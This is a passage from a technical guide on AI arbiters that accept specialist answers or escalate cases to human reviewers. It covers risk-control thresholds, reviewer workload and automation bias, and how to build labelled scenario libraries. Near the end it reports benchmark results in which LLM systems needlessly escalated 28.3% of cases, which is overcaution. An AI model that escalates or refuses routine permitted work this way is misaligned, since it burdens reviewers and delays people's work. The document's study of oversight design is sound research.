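Pollack and colleagues checked the rules instead of individual cases by having an LLM agent compare 113 certified rules with medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for 8. One of the eight is a rule to leave the normal order for some kidneys with good donor scores but high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function. Recent studies suggest that such kidneys can last as well as others after a transplant. A model can learn such a rule accurately from past refusals, so it may be confident and agree with other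 models even if the refusals were a mistake. The researchers describe the audit as exploratory, and the recommendations still need clinical review.

The arbiter could also send a random sample of unanimous cases to a human. A 2% sample would catch only about 2% of the errors in those cases, but it would show how common such errors are.

Fixed rules are useful when an error would be so harmful that no probability estimate is good enough. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 99.9%, and a library of a few hundred cases is too small to distinguish 99.9% from 99%. Escalating every such case avoids the need for an estimate. But high-stakes cases aren't always uncertain. US policy requires a patient's written consent before a hospital offers a kidney with a donor risk score above 85%. In the kidney study, both models certified the same action for about 95% of kidneys in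 that range. Abstentions and single certifications were most common between 60% and 85%, where the consent rule doesn't apply.

### Thresholds with a limit on errors

Some organisations can't quantify the harm of an error but can say how many errors they will tolerate. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method that turns that limit into a threshold for escalation. It needs a score that tends to be higher for wrong answers, and a set of calibration cases with known answers that were not used to build the arbiter.

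The engineer tries different thresholds on the calibration cases and counts how many wrong answers the arbiter would accept at each one. If there are *n* calibration cases and the arbiter accepts *k* wrong answers, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 100 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the arbiter may accept at most four wrong answers. Five would be exactly 5% of the sample, but the formula adds one to allow for the new case. On average, the chance that the arbiter accepts a wrong answer to a new case is then at most 5%. Unlike the cost rule, this doesn't require accurate probabilities. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) points out that confidence scores that are accurate on average don't by themselves put any limit on errors.

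The limit usually applies to wrong acceptances as a share of all cases, including the escalated ones. If the arbiter accepts an answer in half of its cases and the limit is 5%, up to 10% of the accepted answers can be wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes alternatives that control the error rate among accepted answers, which probably matters more to someone relying on them.

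An arbiter can always meet the error limit by escalating more cases, so its coverage, the share of cases it answers without a human, also matters. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested three small models on science questions with an error limit of 10%. Qwen3-4B had an error rate of 12.6% when it answered every question. Risk control reduced this to 7.0%, and the model still answered 85% of the questions. Gemma-3-4B's error rate fell from 22.3% to 5.4%, but it answered only 29%.

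Risk control can force an arbiter to escalate every case if its score is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. The four LLMs in the study of writing systems all gave the same wrong answer on 5.7% of items. If an arbiter for those models used disagreement as its only score and had an error limit of 5%, accepting only the unanimous answers would already exceed the limit, so it would have to escalate every case.

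Li and colleagues used risk control to set the thresholds for their combined estimate, with a limit of 5% for each finding. On new X-rays, 13 of the 14 findings met the limit, and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) exceeded it at 5.9%. The calibration set had about 14,000 images, so chance would normally cause a difference of only a few tenths of a percentage point. Having several images of the same patient would make that difference somewhat larger.

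They also added risk control to MedRAX, an LLM agent that reads chest X-rays and had been deciding for itself when to escalate. On a second collection of X-rays, MedRAX alone accepted 65.6% of findings, and 20.9% of all its cases were wrong acceptances. With risk control, it accepted 68.4%, and wrong acceptances fell to 4.6% on average, though they were above 5% for 3 of the 12 findings. For pneumonia, wrong acceptances rose from 1.4% to 6.3%, probably because the agent had been escalating more of those cases than the limit required.

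The guarantee assumes that new cases are *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely. Moving to a hospital with a different scanner or updating one of the specialists could break this assumption. The guarantee also limits only the average error rate across all cases, so the rate for a rare type of case can be much higher than the limit.

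Systems that act in several steps break the assumption in another way. A robot's early mistake changes every situation that follows, so its individual steps aren't exchangeable. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with this by calibrating on complete tasks. The researchers run the robot from start to finish with a given threshold for requesting help and record whether it succeeds. The limit then applies to failed tasks rather than single steps, because whole tasks are easier to treat as exchangeable. *CORA* (2026) applies risk control to agents that operate mobile phones, and limits the rate of harmful actions among those they carry out.

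## What happens after a case reaches a human?

A test on stored cases counts an escalation as correct if the arbiter should have passed the case on. In practice, escalation helps only if the person has the information needed to decide, decides in time, and makes a better decision than the arbiter would have. The best evidence for this comes from customer service and breast screening.

### Customer service at Alibaba

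*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. For 302 workers, an LLM agent answered some routine chats while the worker supervised and could take over. The other 345 answered every chat themselves. The agent was a single system, not an arbiter over several specialists, but it raises the same questions about handing a case to a person.

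On routine chats, the agent cut the average duration by about 15% but lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The workers' other chats became slightly faster and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. Routine chats were only 5.8% of the total, so the average duration across all chats fell by 3%, with no clear change in quality.

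The agent handled 11,069 chats, and a worker took over 65% of them. A monitoring program triggered some of these escalations for technical reasons (the request was beyond the agent's abilities) and others for emotional reasons (the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful). In the rest, the worker stepped in first. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the control group had handled alone, and the table shows the differences. Repeat contacts are customers who came back about the same issue within seven days.

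| How the chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (could be chance) | −0.52 |
| No human involved | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The paper gives the increase in duration for emotional escalations as 40.8%, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to 50%.

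After a technical escalation, customers ended up about as well off as if a human had helped them from the start, although it took longer. They were clearly worse off after an emotional escalation. If the labelled scenarios mark both kinds as correct escalations, testing against them won't show this difference.

The matching probably exaggerates the harm in the emotional group, because those chats had already gone badly, while many of the matched chats involved customers who never became annoyed. Ratings also fell by 0.86 points when no human was involved, so customers may have disliked talking to the agent. Customers rated only 17% of the chats in the experiment.

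### Who starts the handover, and when

The monitoring program usually triggered emotional escalations late in a chat. Workers then sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. They also did less to seek information or offer solutions, but showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort when a chat seems beyond saving. Pay may also have mattered, because workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats but were paid for routine chats only by number. The same pay rule applied to both kinds of escalation, though, so it can't explain the difference between them.

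When workers stepped in themselves, it was usually earlier, and ratings fell by much less than after an emotional escalation. The workers put in about as much effort as after a technical escalation, so the timing seems to matter more than who starts the handover. But workers chose these chats, and may have picked ones they could still rescue. Alibaba's records also don't show how many of the chats involved technical problems and how many involved emotional ones. A better test would randomly assign some workers a monitoring program that reacts to earlier signs of frustration.

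For an arbiter that works on a continuing case, a library of labelled scenarios should record when a person needs to take over as well as whether they should. Escalating at the tenth message may be too late even if the label is "call a human".

### Breast screening: how many cases need arbitration?

In many European screening programmes, two people read each mammogram separately. A pair or panel then reviews some or all of the cases that either reader flags and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If an AI system is one of the readers, people have to arbitrate between it and a radiologist.

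*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI on stored mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then made new arbitration decisions. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) added a different AI system to double reading for 15,356 women in Germany. This study was prospective, so the decisions affected real patients.

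| Setting | Arbitrated without AI | Arbitrated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| London centre that arbitrates disagreements only | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| London centre that arbitrates every recall | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| German programme, AI as third reader | 9.1% | 14.7% |

Arbitrations more than doubled at the first London centre but rose by only 22% at the second, where readers already reviewed every proposed recall. The local rule for what counts as a dispute can therefore affect the workload as much as the AI does.

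Two other prospective studies found similar volumes. In Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI read each of 55,581 women's mammograms, and 10.8% went to a consensus discussion (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). In Scotland, an AI used as an extra check after normal double reading flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women (12.4%) whom the human readers had not recalled (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*).

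### How often do arbiters discard a correct AI finding?

In the London study, arbiters overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 2,307 women without cancer and 93 with cancer. About 96% of these decisions were right, but the 93 errors removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. With more than three years of follow-up, Warren and colleagues could include the 371 cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. The AI had flagged about 105 of these, and the arbiters dismissed 80 of those flags.

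The AI and the first human reader together had flagged 34.0% of the cancers found at the next screening, compared with 12.8% for two human readers. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8.1% and 5.5%. Across all cancers and all women, the system with AI was about as accurate as two human readers.

Some of the 93 flags were right only by luck. Experts had marked the location of the cancer in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of those the AI had highlighted only the wrong places. An arbiter who looked there and saw healthy tissue had good reason to dismiss the flag. In another 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, so arbiters who dismissed those flags more clearly discarded useful evidence.

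The prospective studies can't yet give a comparable count. The Scottish reviewers recalled 55 of the 1,345 flagged women and found 11 cancers, but de Vries and colleagues did not yet have follow-up on the other 1,290, whom the reviewers dismissed. In Germany, AI flags added 861 cases to the consensus meetings, which led to 149 more recalls and 10 more cancers being found. Lehnen and colleagues counted women without further tests as cancer-free, so a wrongly dismissed flag would not show up as an error.

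A later analysis of the Stockholm trial suggests that radiologists wanted stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 14.2% of women flagged by a single radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. About 10 of every 1,000 AI flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 5 of every 1,000 flags from a single radiologist, even though radiologists followed the AI's flags a third as often. They may have distrusted the AI, or it may have flagged signs that are harder for people to see.

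### Seventy hours of review a day

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and escalates 10.5% of them. At four minutes each, the 1,050 escalated cases take 70 hours to review. If one person can do six hours of careful review a day, the organisation needs 12 reviewers. Each additional percentage point of escalation adds almost seven hours of review a day.

Eight reviewers have time for only 720 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 330 a day. Engineers can lower the threshold until the arbiter escalates only 7.2% of cases. If they don't, cases wait longer or reviewers hurry.

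Delays and rushed reviews also change the best threshold. With an error cost of 10, a review cost of 1 and a human accuracy *h* of 0.95, the threshold under the cost rule is 0.85. If delays raise the review cost to 1.5 and rushing lowers *h* to 0.90, the threshold falls to 0.75. An arbiter that is 80% sure should then act on a case that it would have escalated when the queue was short.

When review time is scarce, the cases that benefit most from review should go first. The expected benefit of a review, before subtracting its cost, is the human's advantage in accuracy multiplied by the cost of an error. If *h* is 0.95, reviewing an answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth 1.5 when an error costs 10. Reviewing an answer that is 90% likely to be right is worth 5 when an error costs 100, so that answer should go first even though the arbiter is more confident in it.

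Delays become serious before reviewers are fully busy. In the simplest queueing model, cases reach one reviewer at random times and take four minutes to review on average, with a lot of variation. The average time from arrival to decision is 20 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 80 minutes if the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. Scheduling exactly 70 hours of reviewer time for 70 hours of work would therefore create long waits.

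Raising the threshold for an AI flag can save reviewers a lot of work while missing few cancers. De Vries and colleagues calculated that a stricter setting would have reduced the extra reviews from 1,345 to 896 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. The other 449 reviews found one cancer, and whether they are worth doing depends on what else the reviewers could do with that time.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German system that interrupts radiologists much less often, showing an alert in 0.9% of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every 122 extra reviews in Scotland. This comparison overstates the German system's advantage, because another reader would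 probably have found some of those cancers anyway.

The four-minute figure also needs checking against real reviews. In Scotland, 63% of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds, and fewer than 1% of those led to a recall, compared with five of the 16 that took over two minutes. But 3 of the 11 cancers came from the shortest reviews, so a quick review wasn't necessarily careless.

Escalation can still leave people with less work overall if the AI replaces enough of their other tasks. In London, the AI halved the number of initial human readings. Based on the published counts, and assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading, total reading time fell by about a third at each centre. Warren and colleagues estimate larger savings of 36% and 44%. Neither estimate includes the 8.7% of women whose images the AI could not process and who would still need two human readers.

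### Does seeing the AI's answer sway the reviewer?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated answer and discount evidence against it. It is a particular concern for escalated cases, because the arbiter escalates when the candidate answers are doubtful.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to measure this in pathology. Participants first made their own estimate from a tissue image, then saw the AI's estimate and gave a final one. The researchers counted automation bias, the human version of a harmful acceptance, when a correct first estimate became wrong after the participant saw an incorrect AI estimate. They also measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. Someone who first says 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has moved halfway. Some people might change their minds on a second look even without advice, so the test would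 ideally include a repeat without AI, like Kim's repeat calls to LLMs.

In the mammogram study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Seeing the AI's output reduced the number of cancers they flagged from 318 to 295, and the number of healthy women from 126 to 57. The AI alone flagged 261 cancers and 15 healthy women, so both of the radiologists' counts moved towards the AI's. That change could be worthwhile in a clinic with too many false alarms, even though the radiologists missed 23 more cancers.

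The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. A review screen with a one-click "accept" button and a long form for "reject" would probably lead reviewers to accept more wrong suggestions.

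Experts may be less easily swayed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The effect was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and many of the findings of bias came from paid online participants with no stake in the outcome. But in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs, the median radiologist's rate of disagreement with the AI fell from around 20% to 0% after hospitals introduced the AI. The radiologists may have learned that it was usually right, or stopped checking it carefully.

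People can also trust an AI too little for it to correct many of their mistakes. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. Of these, 51% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and 3% when it didn't.

Showing AI output to a human reviewer can still be part of a system that works well. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. But the AI also determined whether each examination needed one reader or two,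 according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of showing radiologists the AI's findings.

### What should the reviewer see?

A reviewer needs the original input, the candidate answers, the evidence for each and the reason for the escalation. For the damaged bearing, an engineer could see the vibration recording with markers at 107 and 162 beats a second, the two diagnoses, and a note that the specialists disagree about which ring is damaged. If the only reason given were "low confidence", the engineer would have to work out what the problem is.

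The evidence should be specific enough to check. The London arbiters saw boxes around suspicious areas but no confidence scores. In the 93 cases where they wrongly overruled the AI, it had drawn an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest showing fewer false marks, a confidence score for each box and the type of abnormality. Poorly calibrated confidence scores could also mislead.

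Reviewers are most useful when they have information that the specialists lacked. Of the AI flags that reviewers dismissed in Scotland, they dismissed 54% because earlier mammograms, which the AI had not seen, showed no notable change. But arbiters in London had earlier images in 75% of the cases where they wrongly dismissed a cancer, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases with AI. A lack of visible change may have reassured them too much.

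The system can limit the influence of the AI's answers by showing the reviewer the input first, asking for a preliminary decision, and only then revealing the candidate answers. The German and Stockholm studies similarly hid the AI's findings during the initial readings and showed them at the consensus meeting. This records what people thought before they saw the AI's output, although the people at the meeting weren't always the original readers.

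If a preliminary decision adds one minute to each of 1,050 daily reviews, reviewers need another 17.5 hours a day. An organisation that can't spare the time could require preliminary decisions only for high-stakes cases and a random sample of the rest. The sample would show how often reviewers correct a mistake after seeing the AI's answer, and how often they change a right decision to a wrong one.

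## How is a labelled scenario library built?

A labelled scenario library contains the past cases and stored specialist answers required for replay. Similar collections exist in two older fields. Researchers who study Rice's problem of choosing among programs share results through the Algorithm Selection Library (ASlib), and developers of self-driving cars maintain databases of traffic situations.

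*ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a 2014 competition in which 35 programs tried to solve 300 logical problems. The best program solved 77% of them, and a chooser that always picked the best program for each problem would have solved 92%. To test a real chooser, researchers only have to look up the recorded result of the program it picks for each problem, so they all get the same results whatever computer they use.

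An entry for the damaged bearing described earlier might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier and library version | Case 412, version 1.3 |
| Group | Motor 7, bearing 2 |
| Inputs | Vibration recording, motor speed |
| Specialist outputs | Classifier: outer ring, 83% confident. LLM: inner ring, 70% confident |
| Acceptable answers | Outer ring |
| Must a human decide? | No |
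| Source of the label | An engineer opened the bearing |
| Split | Final test |

### Choosing the unit

Each entry should cover one decision by the arbiter. In the chest X-ray system described earlier, the arbiter accepted or escalated each of 14 findings separately, so one image would give 14 entries. For a customer service chat, an entry could be the conversation up to a certain message, so the labels show whether and when to call a human.

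*TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of unit to test routers inside LLM agents, which call a model many times during one task. Each of its 970 entries, taken from 520 tasks, contains the messages, tool results and partly edited code that the router would see before one call.

### Recording what the arbiter would have seen

An entry should contain everything available to the arbiter at the time of the decision and nothing that became known later. Accident reports need particular care because investigators write them after they know the outcome. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) used public reports on subjects such as aviation accidents and emergency management to build 600 scenarios. In each, an LLM receives a request from a supervisor or colleague and must comply, refuse or escalate. One LLM helped condense the reports, and another looked for wording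 that gave away the correct label. The researchers removed the scenarios it flagged, and people checked a sample of 100.

The library should also keep scenarios with missing inputs. ASlib records how long each input feature took to compute and whether the computation failed. In one collection of logical formulas, the computation failed 37% of the time for one group of features. If engineers left out such cases, the arbiter would run on incomplete inputs for the first time after deployment.

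ASlib stores features of the problems but not the problems themselves, so nobody can run a new program using ASlib alone. An arbiter library should keep the original inputs, because engineers will probably want to replace a specialist at some point.

### Running every specialist

Every specialist should then answer every scenario, even if the live system would have called only some of them. Records from live use can be misleading. For example, if a router sent only easy cases to a cheap model, that model would look better in the records than it is.

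For each answer, the library needs the full output, the stated confidence, the specialist's exact version and settings, and whether it finished or ran out of time. It should also keep any second choices, which helped the arbiter for brain recordings.

Running every specialist on every scenario can take a lot of processor time. According to *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024), several of ASlib's 44 collections took more than 100 days of it, and some took up to three years. With LLMs, the cost comes mostly from calls. For example, five specialists that each answer 2,000 scenarios three times produce 30,000 answers.

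Simple checks can catch mistakes at this stage, and Bischl and colleagues report that errors are common when researchers first submit a collection. ASlib's website checks for cases with identical features, which may be the same case run twice. It also flags a program if another program does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. Such a specialist adds nothing to the selector oracle's accuracy, so it may not be worth keeping.

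### Labelling acceptable answers

Some cases have more than one right answer, such as two equally good repair plans. The library should therefore store a list of acceptable answers for each case, and a candidate counts as right if it matches any of them.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how LLM agents handle risk, instead dropped eight samples after human labelling, four because the situation was unclear and four because several labels were defensible. Dropping such cases simplifies scoring, but an arbiter library shouldn't do it routinely. Unclear cases are often the ones most worth escalating, and leaving them out would make the arbiter's job look easier than it is.

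### Two reasons to escalate

A must-escalate case is one that the arbiter should pass to a human, either because no specialist gave an acceptable answer or because a human should make the decision regardless of the specialists' answers. For example, a hospital might require a doctor to approve every change of treatment, even when all the AI specialists recommend the right one.

| | Some candidate is acceptable | No candidate is acceptable |
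|---|---|---|
| A human must decide | Escalate | Escalate |
| No such requirement | Pick an acceptable answer | Escalate |

The library should record the two reasons for escalation separately because they change at different times. One reason is that no candidate is acceptable. A program can check this by comparing the stored outputs with the acceptable answers, and must check again whenever a specialist changes. The other reason is that a human must decide, which depends on the case and the organisation's policy, so improving a specialist doesn't change it. If both reasons shared a single "escalate" label, engineers who upgraded a specialist wouldn't know which labels to update.

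Without escalation labels, a test can penalise an agent for correctly escalating. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) describes this problem in simulated customer service. An agent correctly found that a customer's SIM card was locked and called a human because it couldn't unlock the card itself. The LLM judge marked the task as failed because the agent had handed it over.

Engineers can also create cases that need a human. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information that an agent needs and lets the agent ask a person for it. Labelling these cases as needing a human is reliable because the task is impossible without the missing information. Models completed 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask. Artificial gaps may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, so a library should also include cases from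 real use that must be escalated.

### Who decides the labels?

The best source for a correct answer is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the candidates, such as what an engineer finds on opening the bearing or what happens when a programmer runs the code. What people did at the time is weaker evidence because they may have been wrong, as doctors may have been when they refused the kidneys.

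The people responsible for the organisation's policy should write the rule for must-escalate labels, and people who know the field should apply it. The arbiter's developers shouldn't have the final say, because they may unintentionally favour labels that suit their system. *SCOPE* (2026) gives a fairly precise rule for customer service, under which a chatbot should call a human if the customer raises the same unresolved request at least three times. Rewording the request or complaining that it is still unresolved counts, but adding new information doesn't.

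People may disagree even when they have a written policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged the same customer service conversations. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (kappa 0.69). They agreed 65% of the time on whether it had followed the policy, and 74% after a revision. But kappa for the policy judgments was still only 0.31 after the revision, because both people were now calling more conversations compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

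By contrast, Sheshanarayana and Magar report high agreement among three people who independently reviewed some of the *DiscernBench* scenarios. Those scenarios were short, and the instructions covered a common borderline case. When refusing and escalating both seemed right, the label was the main action. This rule makes labels consistent, but an arbiter that chose the other action may not have made a serious mistake.

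The procedure in *AURA-Eval* is a good model for cases that need judgment. Three people label each item without seeing any LLM's label, and reviewers settle the remaining disagreements. The original labels are kept alongside the final one, so engineers can check whether an arbiter's supposed errors fall mostly on cases that people also found hard to label.

Labels can also conflict with the policy they are meant to follow. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) checks for this with two LLMs. The first lists the rules in the policy documents, with exact quotations. The second receives the rules, the facts of a case and its label, and judges whether the label follows. *AppSci-Bench* tests that judgment by removing the rules that supposedly support the label and, separately, the same number of random rules. The second LLM should stop finding that a well-founded label follows when its supporting rules are removed,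 but not when random rules are.

In a contract-checking task, the policy defined some terms more narrowly than the labellers did, so a system that followed the policy perfectly would have lost marks. Checking the labels with an LLM isn't conclusive, because an LLM that sees a label may find a way to justify it.

### Wrong labels

When an LLM judge decides which candidate answers are right, its errors can create false must-escalate cases. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) had four Gemma models answer 51,689 questions. According to an LLM judge, no model gave a correct and complete answer to 17.0% of them.

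Some of these failures came from the test itself. A length limit cut off 65% of answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 57% on MedQA, a medical test. Other answers didn't state their choice in the expected form. The judge also made mistakes in both directions:

| Largest model's accuracy | According to the judge | According to the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.3% | 82.1% |
| MedQA | 88.8% | 83.3% |

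Garg and Sagtani think the judge gave too much credit to fluent medical writing. The judge was also one of the four models under test. The answer-key figures leave out responses with no readable choice, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

The study also estimates how often all four models were really wrong, but those estimates are probably too high. On MedQA, it gives about 16.7% according to the answer key, compared with 3.0% according to the judge. The 16.7% is the largest model's error rate, and smaller models may have answered some of those questions correctly. Finding the true figure would require checking all four models' answers against the key on each question.

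Engineers building an arbiter library should use an answer key where one exists and record a cut-off answer as cut off. They should also read a sample of the cases where every specialist supposedly failed before treating them as cases to escalate to a human.

### Unstable labels

A specialist may answer a case correctly on one run and fail it on the next. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, tested six models on 200 questions from each of three collections. They reworded each question in five ways and ran every model five times on each version. The best model for a question could change between runs on 97% of graduate-level science questions, 66.5% of reading questions and 64.5% of mathematics questions.

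These figures measure only whether the winner changed between samples, so they don't mean that 97% of labels are wrong. It is more useful to compare the label from one run with the label from all 25, and on the reading questions these differed 47% of the time. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* also found that labels from repeated runs led to better routing decisions on science questions.

Storing only one run from each specialist is a bigger problem for a router than for an arbiter, because an arbiter chooses between the stored answers, and whether each one is right doesn't change. But a trained selector also learns how reliable each specialist is on each type of case, and a single run can give a misleading estimate of that.

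The number of runs each scenario needs depends on the task. *Switchcraft* (2026) ran models 20 times on requests to use software tools. Most models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given request, so repeated runs added little. Engineers could run 50 scenarios several times each before deciding whether to pay for repeated runs of the whole library.

### Keeping related cases together

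Engineers need separate scenarios for training the arbiter, choosing its escalation threshold and testing the result. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a system for business tasks that chooses its threshold on one set of cases and freezes it before the final test. The system aims five percentage points above the required reliability, because a threshold that only just meets a target on one sample often misses it on the next. ASlib stores the split in a file, and the competitions described in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) used such files to specify the training and test cases.

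Cases from the same machine or patient must all go into the same split. Otherwise, a model can recognise the machine instead of the fault. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* by keeping each trained model fixed and changing only the test recordings. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

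| Test recordings | Case Western Reserve | Paderborn |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings that were not in training | 63.2% | 54.3% |
| Training bearings under other operating conditions | 100.0% | 86.9% |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 100.0% | 98.6% |

On the Case Western Reserve collection, a model that looked perfect was only slightly better than guessing on new bearings. Testing a model on bearings that also appear in its training data is a common mistake. Of the 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split the recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition or a similar property, and one didn't explain its split. None reported keeping all of a bearing's recordings in the same subset.

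A bad split can also change which model looks best. In a simulation, a model that was good at memorising individual bearings beat a simpler one when the same bearings appeared in training and testing, but usually lost on new bearings. An arbiter tuned on data split this way could learn to choose the wrong specialist.

The specialists' own training data can cause the same problem. Suppose a classifier was trained on the motors in the library. It will almost always be right about those motors, so the arbiter will learn to choose its answers, even though it may be much worse on a new motor. Engineers should test specialists on machines or patients that were not in their training data. For an LLM that may have read public datasets, recent private cases are safer.

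Different versions of a scenario also belong in the same split. Sheshanarayana and Magar wrote each request in four ways: neutral, urgent, backed by authority, and backed by what others were doing. This gives 2,400 entries but only 600 independent situations.

When the records don't identify the bearing, Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor instead, and keeping nearby sensors together because they may pick up the same vibration. Some collections can't be split properly. The Case Western Reserve collection has only one set-up with healthy bearings, so it can't be used to test how well a model recognises a healthy bearing it hasn't seen.

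### Versions and tags

Any change to the specialists, labels or splits should create a new version of the library. Yang and colleagues apply this rule to *TwinRouterBench* because their labels depend on which models are available. When a specialist changes, engineers have to rerun it on every scenario and recalculate which scenarios have no acceptable candidate. When the escalation policy changes, people have to review the affected labels. Two arbiters' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same version.

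Databases of driving scenarios have to combine recordings from many sources. *scenario.center* (2024) describes one that automatically turns recordings of real traffic into scenarios. Companies are likely to use many different formats, according to *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) by TNO, a Dutch research organisation. TNO led the work on ISO 34504, *Road vehicles* (2024), a standard that provides common tags for categorising, filtering and sharing scenarios. An arbiter library could have tags for the type of machine, the quality of the recording and the reason for escalation.

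A related standard, ISO 34505, *Road vehicles* (2025), covers how to turn a scenario into a test case, which needs an identifier, a purpose, inputs, steps and an expected result. Separating scenarios from test cases is useful for arbiters because one scenario can support several tests. The damaged bearing could appear once with both specialists working and once with the classifier offline, and the right action might differ. The standard also covers how to assess a scenario's frequency, complexity and criticality. Frequency is particularly important if rare cases make up a larger share of the library than of real life.

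### Adding more rare cases

If 2% of real cases need a human, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 such cases. To get 300, engineers would have to label about 15,000 cases. They can save work by adding more must-escalate cases, which is called *enriching* the library, but this changes how often an escalation appears justified.

Suppose an arbiter escalates 80% of the cases that need a human and 10% of those that don't. *Precision* is the share of its escalations that are justified. For 1,000 cases, the results are:

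| | Enriched library | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that need a human | 300 | 20 |
| Of these, escalated | 240 | 16 |
| Other cases | 700 | 980 |
| Of these, escalated | 70 | 98 |
| Precision | 77% | 14% |

The arbiter behaves the same way in both columns. In the library, 77% of escalations are justified, but in real use only about one in seven is. A manager who saw only the library figure would badly misjudge how reviewers will spend their time.

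Engineers can correct for this if they know how common must-escalate cases are in practice. They weight each type of case by its share in practice divided by its share in the library. Each must-escalate case gets a weight of 0.02 / 0.30, or about 0.067, and every other case gets 0.98 / 0.70, or 1.4. The 240 justified escalations then count as 16 and the 70 unjustified ones as 98, which gives a precision of 14%. This works only if the added must-escalate cases resemble real ones. If engineers picked obvious examples, the arbiter would probably catch fewer than 80% in real use.

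Enrichment also distorts probabilities. If a selector trained on this library estimates a 50% chance that a case needs a human, the real chance is about 4.5%. To correct the estimate, engineers multiply the estimated odds by (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.30 / 0.70), or about 0.048. Without this correction, the cost rule would send far too many cases to people.

In *DiscernBench*, a third of the scenarios are labelled "escalate". Sheshanarayana and Magar tested eight LLMs, first alone and then in a system where three specialists advised a final decision-maker. On average, a single LLM escalated 3.8% of the cases that didn't need it, and the system with specialists escalated 28.3%. If those rates held in a workplace with 10,000 cases, 2% of which needed escalation, there would be about 370 unnecessary escalations with the single LLM and 2,800 with the specialists. The specialists were all told to look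 for some kind of risk, so specialists with other instructions might be less cautious.

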